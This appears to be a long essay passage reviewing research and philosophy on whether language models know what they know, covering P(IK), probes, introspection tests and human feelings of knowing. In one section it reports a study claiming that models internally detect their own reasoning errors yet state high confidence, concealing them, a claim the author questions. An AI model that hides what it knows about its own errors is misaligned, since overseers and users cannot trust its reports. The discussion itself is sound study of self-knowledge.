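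Part of the explanation may be that the model does not yet have an answer to know. Most people, if asked whether they know what 47 × 38 is, would say no, but that they could work it out. P(IK) doesn't distinguish knowing an answer from being able to work it out, because it is the probability that the model will produce a right answer by whatever means it uses. A correct high P(IK) may be second-order knowledge when the question is the capital of Australia, but for a competition maths problem it is a forecast that the model can work out an answer it does not yet know.

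Still, models settle some things earlier than their visible reasoning suggests. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models to predict whether they would call an external tool, and the probes were right over 90% of the time before the models had written any reasoning. Choosing whether to use a tool is much simpler than solving a problem, but the result means that a model that hasn't started reasoning may already have decided.

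### Judging afterwards

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked each model to estimate its probability of success before it answered and again afterwards. The later estimates were usually better, with the largest gains in maths, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separated right from wrong answers on logic questions better beforehand. The average AUROC of probes on five open models also rose after the answer, from 0.696 to 0.756 on factual questions, from 0.628 to 0.722 on logic, and from 0.634 to 0.668 on maths.

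Kale then trained a predictor on only the states from before the answer, using the later probe's estimates as its target instead of right-or-wrong labels. Kale reports that it closed 66% of the AUROC gap between the earlier and later probes on factual questions and 59% on logic, but only 32% in maths. For facts and logic, then, much of the apparent benefit of waiting for the answer was available beforehand to a predictor trained on better targets.

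Asking a model for its confidence may not be the best way to get its judgement, either before or after it answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and the effort the task took. The most informative scale for each model beat confidence by an average of between 6.7 and 10.1 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the models and the difficulty. This overstates the advantage somewhat, because confidence was one of the seven scales, so the best scale couldn't do worse than confidence. But effort was most often the best scale, especially on tasks that need reasoning. Ability and confidence were usually better for recalling facts.

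That pattern makes sense if the ratings reflect how the work went. A long struggle with a proof suggests that the proof may be wrong, but recalling a wrong date takes no more effort than recalling the right one. Larger models also gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks, so the ratings don't depend on the task alone.

Reflecting on effort also helped one model decide in advance which questions to answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to reflect before deciding whether to answer a hard question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. On the questions it chose to answer, it was right 35.2% of the time after reflecting on its confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's results hardly changed under any condition.

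### Solving the problem in order to judge it

Predicting and judging are hard to separate in models that can reason before they reply. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* asked models whether they thought they could solve a competition maths problem, and to give only a brief explanation and a yes or no. Models trained for reasoning often solved the problem first and based their reply on how that went.

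This finding was incidental. The experiment compared models two at a time to see whether the one more confident about a problem was also more likely to get it right. In most subjects, there was almost no such relationship after adjusting for differences in overall accuracy. In maths, the relationship was statistically significant only when a model trained for reasoning was compared with one that was not. The reasoning models were better at predicting their own correctness largely because they had just worked through the problem.

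To count such cases, the researchers used a program that looked for five signs of a worked solution, such as numbered steps, phrases like "which gives", and a length of over 120 words. A response with three of these signs counted as solving. The researchers set this threshold by reading examples and had no independent labels to check the program against, so the exact rates are uncertain, though the difference between the two types of model was large.

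The paper does not count this as metacognition. Its definition requires a model to assess its capabilities "without exercising those capabilities", and it describes the reasoning models as computing rather than introspecting. That definition is reasonable for someone deciding which of several models to send a problem to, since a forecast that takes as much computation as solving the problem is not much use. But it seems too strict as an account of self-knowledge. Someone asked whether they know their sister's phone number may run through the digits before saying yes. They have exercised the ability in question, but nobody would conclude that they don't know that they know the number.

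Checking for the phone number brings up something the person already knew, whereas a model that has just solved a maths problem now knows the answer but probably did not when the question arrived. If the model then says "Yes, I can solve this", the claim is true and well supported, but it is not evidence that the model was already aware that it could.

Solving the problem first also brings P(IK) close to P(True). If the model has drafted an answer a and would give it again, π(a) is nearly 1 and the formula above reduces to P(IK) ≈ P(True | a). The remaining question, whether the draft is right, is about mathematics.

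### Learning about oneself by looking at the world

An influential view in philosophy holds that people ordinarily learn about their own minds in this outward-looking way. In *Eyes Directed Outwards*, Conlan, Merlo and Wright quote an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things you would if they had asked whether there will be one, rather than searching your mind for a belief. Philosophers call the question about belief "transparent" to the question about the world.

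Alex Byrne made this into a rule, which the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) gives as "If p, believe that you believe that p". The rule can hardly go wrong, although it looks like a bad inference because the fact that it is raining is no evidence that anyone believes it is. Barnett explains in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief* that nobody can infer something from a premise without believing the premise, so whoever follows the rule does have the belief. This is true even when p is false. If someone thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and concludes that they believe it, their conclusion is correct.

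The same method doesn't work for knowledge. The corresponding rule would be "If p, believe that you know that p", and the person who thinks the capital is Sydney would conclude that they know it. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, Byrne's rule would give 100 true conclusions about what it believes, assuming that it believes its answers. The rule for knowledge would give at most 70 true conclusions. It wouldn't help to pick them out, because the model would claim to know every answer, so the AUROC of those claims would be 0.5.

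To do better, the model has to consider how good the case for p is, as well as whether p is true. P(True) requires this, and a model also does it when it checks its working for mistakes. The model is thinking about the problem throughout, but it can still learn something about itself because the answer it is checking is its own. Another solver who did the same working would find out whether the answer was correct, but not whether the model had the correct answer. So P(True) can lead to second-order knowledge even though it is a question about the world.

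Some philosophers doubt that the transparent route gives the kind of self-knowledge people care about. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, argues that it yields only inferential knowledge of one's beliefs, because the justification comes partly from other things one has reason to believe. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* argues that it doesn't explain privileged access to one's beliefs. Even if both objections are right, the model could still know that it knows, because most knowledge is inferential and premise 4 of the argument requires only a good enough basis.

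Byrne's rule is safe for people because a person who reasons from p believes p. Language models raise a more awkward problem, since a model can write a line of working in a character's voice or produce a draft that it would not repeat. If a model gets a problem right on two runs out of three and carefully checks a correct draft, it would report near certainty. That confidence would be right for the draft but too high for a fresh attempt, where the model's chance of success is still 67%.

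## Whether the prediction is about the model's own knowledge

Checking a draft and forecasting a fresh attempt both estimate whether an output will be correct. The argument for second-order knowledge requires that this estimate be about what the model knows (premise 2) and that it belong to the model, not just to the researchers who read it (premise 3).

### Right answers without knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on whether the model's answers were correct, so the label "I know" meant "I will probably answer correctly". A model can get that label without understanding the question, as in the composite number case, which they credit to Owain Evans.

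Multiple-choice tests make lucky answers common. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, it should get about 70 right, about ten of them by luck. Good self-predictions would identify the guesses by giving each a 25% chance of being right. Partial knowledge is harder to separate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". A model might know only that Pauling died in 1994 and that the Golden Gate is not a person. If it guessed between the other two, it would be right half the time, so a self-prediction of 50% would be accurate even though the model doesn't know who won.

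An answer can also be right every time for a bad reason. A pupil who thinks that a country's capital is always its largest city will say "Paris" whenever someone asks for the capital of France. Anyone who has seen her marks can correctly predict that she will get France right and Australia wrong. But she doesn't know that Paris is the capital, because her rule works for France only by accident. Similarly, a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, and a marker that checks only the final answer will mark it correct.

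The labels can also miss knowledge. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at cases where a model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one test, a probe on the model's internal states still identified the right answer 74% of the time. If having the information in that form counts as knowing, some "I don't know" labels are false.

A model that correctly answers an open question about facts probably knows the answer. Hardly anyone names Canberra as Australia's capital by luck, so a model that does so on all 30 attempts very likely has the information. Correct answers are weaker evidence of knowledge on multiple-choice tests like MMLU, where a model could predict its results well by judging how often its partial knowledge leads to the right letter.

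### Whose prediction it is

A neurologist who watches a patient's brain on a scanner might learn to predict which names the patient will fail to recall. Even if the predictions were excellent, they would be the neurologist's rather than the patient's. Researchers who train a probe on a model's internal states to predict whether its answers are correct are in much the same position.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to tell whether a model's written solution to a maths problem had reached the right answer. On new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, the highest among the five models tested this way. The model's own confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.67, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. On 18 problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the probe's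 average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe was picking up more than the difficulty of each problem. Similarly, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a probe could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence reflected little more than whether its answer looked plausible.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them, partly because a classifier based on word frequencies did much worse than the probe when both had only the first step of a solution. But word frequencies are a poor guide to whether maths is right, and a competent reader might have spotted the errors in the text.

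They also tried to use the error signal to improve the model's maths, and failed. Using the probe to choose the best of 12 attempts gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. They infer that the signal is a by-product that doesn't influence the reasoning. But a model can notice that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, so this isn't quite the right test of awareness. A better test would be to change the signal and see whether the model became less confident or declined to answer.

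In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared two probes, one for how often a model answers a question correctly and one for the confidence it states. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of the model's internal states. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which suggests that the model's stated confidence draws on something other than what the accuracy probe uses. This isn't proof, because perpendicular probes can still give correlated readings if the features they use are correlated. When Miao and Ungar compared average states instead, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and fell to −0.63 when it solved the problem at the same time.

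The researchers then used the accuracy probe's readings to steer the model's stated confidence, which improved its calibration by a factor of four to seven. It is as if the neurologist told the patient each prediction and the patient repeated it. The patient's reports would become accurate, but only because of the neurologist's scanner. The case would be less clear if engineers built the probe and the steering permanently into the model, because the enlarged system would then be using its own internal states.

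A neurologist's prediction about what a patient can remember doesn't affect what the patient says or does. People who doubt that they can remember a name tend to hesitate, admit it or look the name up. An estimate is more plausibly the model's own if it has effects like these. P(IK), the model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, is hard to classify because the model outputs it separately from the text. A model could have a P(IK) of 10% and still answer as confidently as usual.

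### States that the model acts on

Kumaran and colleagues found an internal state that does affect a model's behaviour. Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions that had four answers and a fifth option to abstain. The researchers averaged the model's internal states on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 questions where this preference was weak. While the model answered new questions, they added this difference to its states to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the largest subtraction and on 7.0% with the largest addition.

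It is less clear that this state is confidence. The researchers defined it by comparing the best answer with the abstain option, so it may simply make abstaining more or less attractive. Their results for GPT-4o give some evidence for confidence, because they measured the model's confidence in a round with no option to abstain, and this predicted which questions it would later skip. The effect was about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty, which they estimated from GPT-4o's accuracy when they shuffled the options.

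Stated confidence also seems to play a real part in how models work. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced it to an internal state that forms just after the answer. For *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence, and only later to decide whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". For four models on two sets of questions, confidence ratings in words predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. The probabilities that the models had assigned to their answers did not consistently predict one better than the other. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that these probabilities could explain, the rest still predicted the decision but hardly predicted correctness.

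If beliefs are partly dispositions to act, stated confidence looks more like the model's own belief but less like knowledge. The belief may also not be about the model. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will be willing to stand by that answer, even if they have never considered whether they know it. To have second-order knowledge, a model would need a state that guides its actions, reliably indicates whether it is right, and is about its own knowledge.

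Training can make self-reports accurate without giving the model such a state. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report how active one of their own neurons was. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, because the models had learned to estimate the value from other cues. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. Including replaced values in the training largely fixed it. Kadavath and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, so P(IK) might also track whether the model will be right without depending on whatever makes it right.

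In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) propose a test for whether a self-report is "grounded", meaning that it shares a cause inside the model with the behaviour it describes. They trained models to choose products for fictional characters, such as washing machines for Gregor Samsa, according to hidden weights on features like noise and price, then had the models state the weights. For each model, they measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for 32 models that reported their weights accurately and 0.08 for 32 that chose well but reported badly. However, all the accurate models were built on a version with more training, which may have raised the similarity in some other way. For self-prediction, the test would be whether the cause of the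 model's answer "Canberra" also raises its estimate that it will be right.

### Knowing it of oneself

Even if a model makes a prediction and acts on it, it may not take the prediction to be about itself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

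Perry argues that no other term can replace "I". "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which itself contains "I". "He" doesn't work either. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, Perry might have seen his own reflection and thought "he is making a mess". That belief would have been true and about Perry, but he would have pushed his cart faster to catch the man.

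Suppose a company uses Llama 3 70B to decide which of several models should answer each question, and it correctly predicts that Llama 3 70B will get a particular question wrong. If it doesn't realise that it is Llama 3 70B, it may avoid sending the question to "Llama 3 70B" and answer it itself, wrongly. The notation KKp uses the same K for the knower and for the one whose knowledge is in question, so it doesn't show whether the knower realises that they are the same.

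More information about the model wouldn't necessarily help. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's example of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. He could read everything written about the hero without realising that he was reading about himself. Similarly, a model could learn its own test scores from published papers and mistake them for another model's.

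Writing "I" doesn't show that a model's prediction is about its own knowledge, since a model also writes "I" when it is playing a character. The word may not be necessary either. Perry groups people by the state they are in, and good-hearted shoppers in the state he would express as "I am making a mess" all look in their own carts. By that standard, a model that declines the question it has been asked because its estimate is low is treating the estimate as its own, whatever words it uses. A P(IK) score that only researchers read doesn't affect the model's behavior in this way. The training doesn't establish that the score is about the model itself, because the training examples would have had exactly the same form if Kadavath and colleagues had taken their labels from another model's answers.

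But acting on a state isn't enough to give a system a belief about itself. A thermostat turns on the heating in its own room and not in the one next door, and nobody thinks it has such a belief.

### Whether the model must represent its own states

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for, which they call privileged access. Second, it must come from a meta-representation, a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". A state that merely varies with another doesn't represent it. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the model's internal numbers get large enough. The rule could be very reliable without representing those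 numbers as the model's own states.

Singh and colleagues used these conditions to re-examine two kinds of experiment. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model was shown short descriptions of people's actions, some of them unethical, sorted into two groups according to the model's own internal states, and then had to sort new descriptions. The groups corresponded to whether the actions were unethical, so the model could have succeeded by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before using them to define the groups. The groups still depended on the model's internal states but no longer corresponded to whether the actions were unethical, and accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always choosing the larger group. When the groups were instead based on the main patterns in the internal states, classifiers given only the input did at least as well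 as the model.

A related experiment comes closer to testing second-order knowledge. Two models had to report how strongly they held a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat both models. The models could therefore have succeeded without access to their own states, though they may have had it.

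In the second kind of experiment, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added a concept to a model's internal states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. This does require privileged access, but a model could pass by noticing that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the internal states alone and used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often still reported an injected thought. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

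A model could fail this test and still have an inner monitor because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a monitor could register what a state contains without registering where it came from. They also note that a model could pass without having a monitor. Better evidence would be a state that covers the right range of cases, that the model uses as information about its own processing, and that researchers can separate from the cue that triggers it. The steering results for abstention are some evidence of this use, but Kumaran and colleagues leave open the possibility that confidence results directly from producing the answer. For example, strong evidence for "Canberra" could raise the model's confidence even if no state in the model represents how strong the evidence is.

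One reply is that second-order knowledge doesn't require introspection in this strong sense. On inferential accounts of self-knowledge, people can learn about their own minds in much the way they learn about other people's, without a dedicated inner monitor. For example, an adult can infer that she knows the capital of France because nearly everyone does, and so form a belief about her own knowledge without inspecting her mind. Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of self-knowledge is easier to have and say their criticism isn't aimed at it.

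That belief is a meta-representation because it is about another of her states. So the reply removes a condition on how the model reaches its conclusion, but the conclusion still has to be about the model. A 90% estimate doesn't qualify if it only means "this question is easy." If it means "I know this," the model should at least be able to give a different estimate of a six-year-old's chance of answering correctly.

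## First-person access and inference from cues in people, animals and models

If an adult concludes that she knows the capital of France because nearly everyone does, she is using evidence that anyone could use. People also seem to have a way of learning about themselves that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. You can know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to rely on your expression, what you tell them or physiological measurements. Philosophers call this asymmetry privileged access.

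### What the privilege consists in

The phrase "first-person access" covers three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a person's access to her own states is exclusive, so nobody else can learn about them in the same way. The second is that her access is more reliable than anyone else's. The third is that it is direct, meaning that she doesn't infer her states from anything.

A person's access to their own states can be exclusive, direct, or more reliable than anyone else's. Hunger seems to fit all three descriptions, but a diabetic who feels shaky and concludes that her blood sugar is low has only exclusive access. Nobody else can feel the shakiness, but she has to infer her blood sugar from it, and a glucose meter would be more accurate. Access can also be more reliable without being exclusive or direct. A man who has kept a diary for thirty years may predict his own moods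 better than his friends can, but he would lose that advantage if one of them read the diary. Access could also be direct without being exclusive. If a surgeon could connect your nerves to another person's stomach, you might feel his hunger as directly as he does.

Exclusive access has a weak form, which covers what other people happen not to know about you, and a strong form, which covers what they couldn't know. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) makes this distinction. You may remember whether you or your friend burned a hand, but anyone who had been there could remember that too. Only you could know how the pain felt to you. From here on, "privileged access" means exclusive access in either form.

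### Feelings of knowing

Most people have at some point been sure they knew a name they couldn't recall. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. It is the closest human counterpart to P(IK), because the person judges that they have the answer before they can produce it.

Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe Hart's *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965) as the first empirical research on the subject. People tried to answer questions such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they failed, they judged whether they would recognise the answer, then tried to pick it from a list such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, these judgements predicted fairly accurately which answers they would recognise. Koriat (1995) notes that many later studies found the same.

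Hart proposed that memory includes a monitor that detects whether an item is stored, even when the person can't retrieve it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for items that aren't stored. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files so that no one has to open one to check that it exists. The monitor would give people exclusive and direct access to whether an item is in their memory. It should also keep working when a search returns the wrong answer, so someone who names Sydney as the capital of Australia might still detect that the correct answer is in their memory.

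The main alternative is that people infer what they know from cues. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter traced quick feelings of knowing to the familiarity of the question. They gave people arithmetic problems, repeating some many times, and asked them to decide in a split second whether to recall the answer or calculate it. When people saw familiar numbers with a different operation, they often chose to recall an answer they had never learned.

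Koriat argued that feelings of knowing also depend on how much comes to mind during the search, whether or not it is right. To test this, he showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they named colours for 18 seconds and then reported as many of the letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, so the students had a reason to leave out letters they doubted. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of recognising the string and tried to pick it out from eight options.

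| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The ratings predicted recognition for 28 of the 30 students, but wrong letters also raised them. When Koriat compared strings with the same number of correct letters, the average rating was higher with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, although recognition was lower in 15 of 19. Two students each once mistakenly reported all four letters of the previous string, and their ratings for those reports averaged 90. If the ratings came from checking memory for the right string, they should have been lower.

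The ratings were accurate anyway because 89% of the letters that students reported were correct, so when a lot came to mind, most of it was right. The accuracy came largely from the students' memory, not from any ability to check it. Feelings of knowing should mislead when a task brings wrong answers to mind more easily than right ones. Koriat had found this in an earlier study in which people matched pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages. On items that most people got wrong, stronger feelings went with wrong answers.

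Koriat chose meaningless strings, an unusual thing to remember, partly to keep familiarity out of the experiment. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* also found, with general knowledge questions, that feelings of knowing rose with how readily a question brought answers to mind, regardless of whether people recognised the right one. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposed that the two kinds of cue can work together, with familiarity acting first and what comes to mind mattering only if the question is familiar enough to prompt a search.

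These results are evidence against direct access to what is in memory, but not against exclusive access. An onlooker could have counted the letters a student reported, but only the student could tell how easily they came. Koriat (2000) holds that the inference behind a feeling of knowing is implicit and unintentional, and that the person is aware only of the feeling, which can then guide what they do. The person may have direct access to the feeling, but what they learn from it about their memory is still inferred.

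### Whether other people's results predict better

Nelson and colleagues tested whether a person's feeling of knowing is more accurate than what an outsider could work out. They gave 168 students general knowledge questions until each student had failed to answer between 12 and 21. The students ranked the questions they had failed to answer by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. Each student then took one of several memory tests, which involved recognising the answers, relearning them or identifying them from brief flashes on a screen.

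The researchers compared each student's own ranking with two others. One used the percentage of other people who could recall each answer, and the other used the average feeling of knowing among people who couldn't. Suppose a student does better on one question than on another. The ranking by other people's recall had a 69% chance of putting those two questions in the right order. The student's own ranking had a 64% chance, and the ranking by other people's feelings had 56%. (These figures convert the paper's correlations of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.12. Apart from the treatment of ties, they are on the same scale as AUROC.)

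A table of other people's results predicted the students' performance better than the students' own judgments did. Nelson and colleagues remark that a medium could use such a table to seem to read minds. When the students judged the same pairs of questions again, they gave the same answer 83% of the time, so unreliable ratings don't explain their poor predictions.

But the students had some information that wasn't in the table. Among pairs of questions that were about equally difficult for other people, the students' rankings were right 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the table. A student who has taken a geography course can consider that when judging whether she will recognise the capital of Delaware, but an average over other people doesn't reflect what she in particular has studied. This is privileged access only in the weak sense, since a classmate would know about the course too.

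An outside observer may predict a model's correctness better overall than the model does because the observer is a better judge of difficulty, even if the model has information about itself that the observer lacks. Finding that information requires comparing their predictions on questions of similar difficulty, or checking whether adding the model's prediction improves the observer's.

### Monkeys that can decline a test

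Animals can't report a feeling of knowing, but they can decline to take a test. In 2001, the psychologist Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them either take a memory test or decline it. Passing the test earned a favourite food and failing it earned nothing, while declining always earned a food they liked less. On some trials they had to take the test, and both monkeys did worse on these than on the tests they chose. They also declined more often when Hampton had shown no picture. They chose before the test appeared, so they couldn't have based the choice on how hard the test looked.

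The monkeys may not have known whether they remembered. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that first-order states, which are about the world and not the animal's own mind, can explain experiments of this kind. On a first-order reading of Hampton's result, a monkey learns to take the test when it has a picture in mind and to decline when it has none, without needing the thought "I remember".

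If that is right, a private signal can guide a decision very well without giving the animal any knowledge about itself. Only the monkey has access to the signal from its memory, so it isn't judging difficulty as an onlooker would, but that access isn't second-order. Experiments in which language models may abstain raise the same problem. Singh and colleagues cite the animal debate as a precedent and say that progress there required neural evidence as well as behaviour.

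### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers holds that people mostly learn what they think the way they learn what others think, by interpreting evidence. They have more evidence in their own case, including their inner speech, mental images and feelings, which they can be aware of without interpretation. But if the words "I should ring Anna" run through your head, you have to interpret them to conclude that you have decided to ring her. You do this quickly and unconsciously, so you seem to have direct access to the decision.

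Confabulation is the best-known evidence for this view. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. They made up a reason that an onlooker might have guessed, which they should not have needed to do if they had direct access to what caused their choice.

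Defenders of direct access can reply that the shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did, not about which pair they preferred. Someone lying still in the dark can know that she is wondering what to cook tomorrow, even though she has no behaviour to interpret. The philosophers David Armstrong and William Lycan explain this by an inner sense that scans a person's mental states, much as sight and hearing provide information about the world. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a dedicated monitoring mechanism. On these views, people use interpretation when the mechanism doesn't give them the information they need, for example when they explain why they did something.

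Some critics of the idea of an inner sense don't share Carruthers's view. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) summarises several of their arguments. One, from Sydney Shoemaker, is that introspection has no organ of its own as sight does. Another is that nobody can check a report of a thought against the thought itself, as one can check the felt position of an arm by looking at it.

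The case for interpretation is strongest for memory, because Koriat could compare what people felt they knew with what they had stored. It is weaker for passing thoughts, because Carruthers and his opponents can often describe the same episode in their own terms. The evidence on memory is more relevant here, since a model's self-prediction is about what it will get right.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

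Researchers with an open language model can read every number inside it and make as many copies as they like, so exclusive access can't mean that nobody else could ever learn the same facts. Definitions of privileged access for models therefore have to limit what the outside observer can use.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say that a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given only the same training data, does not. A model's report that it is bad at three-digit multiplication could qualify. It wouldn't if the training data included many corrections of the model's answers to such problems, because another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

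Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same examples. A model might see the start of a Wikipedia sentence and have to predict the second letter of the word it would write next, without writing the word. In other tasks, it had to predict whether its answer would be an even number or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%.

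The advantage can't be due to one model being more capable, because each model predicted itself better than the other did. A lack of examples doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. But for the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was under one percentage point.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model works out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then reports the "u". This would explain why models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review, since a long text is hard to simulate before writing any of it. Koriat describes people doing something similar. When people are asked only whether they know the answer to a difficult question, they normally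 start looking for it and see what happens.

A model can learn about itself by simulating itself, a method that a different model doesn't have, but Singh and colleagues point out that this doesn't require the model to represent any of its own states. Self-simulation also doesn't help with every prediction. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time.

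Another explanation for the advantage is that a model resembles itself more than it resembles a different model. An identical twin may be good at predicting what her sister will order because they like the same food, without any access to her sister's mind. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models' judgements about language and controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were. Atkinson and colleagues describe the result as showing that similarity largely explained models' apparent advantage in predicting themselves. If a close relative of Llama could predict Llama as well as Llama can, Llama would still have an advantage over less similar models, but it would share that advantage with its relative.

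Evidence from models trained to explain another model's internal states has the same ambiguity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this training usually works better if the explainer starts as a copy of the model it explains. The copy is already suited to reading such states, so it could explain them better without treating them as its own.

### Doing better than an equally cheap outsider

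In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) use a much weaker definition of introspection. Under their definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps cause the description. The model needs no privileged access to the state. The paper counts as introspection a case in which a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token, was high or low.

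Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and says correctly that he has a fever. His fever caused his report, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

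They then repeated the elephant test with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families at temperatures from 0 to 2, this time asking for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models given the same prompt and sentence, and none did better than chance.

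A model could in principle do better. At a high temperature, the software often picks words that the model rated unlikely. A model that detected this could infer its temperature from a cue that another model could only estimate, much as the diabetic infers her blood sugar from feeling shaky. This would fit Song and colleagues' definition, which requires access to be exclusive and more reliable but not direct. They found no sign that the models used such a cue.

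The definition of introspection is demanding even for people. In Nelson and colleagues' study, students' feelings of knowing were less accurate overall than predictions from a table of other people's results, and looking up a number in a table takes less effort than searching one's memory. Whether the students' feelings of knowing would count as introspection depends on whether the effort of using the table includes testing the people whose results it contains.

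Aoki and colleagues require that an observer who sees only the model's input and output be unable to recover the state in question. They told models to write the same sentence 50 times, and after each attempt gave them a score that a probe calculated from their internal states. Since the words couldn't change, a model could raise its score only by changing those states. Four models showed small and inconsistent effects. But this tests control, and people can report many things about themselves that they can't change at will, such as being hungry.

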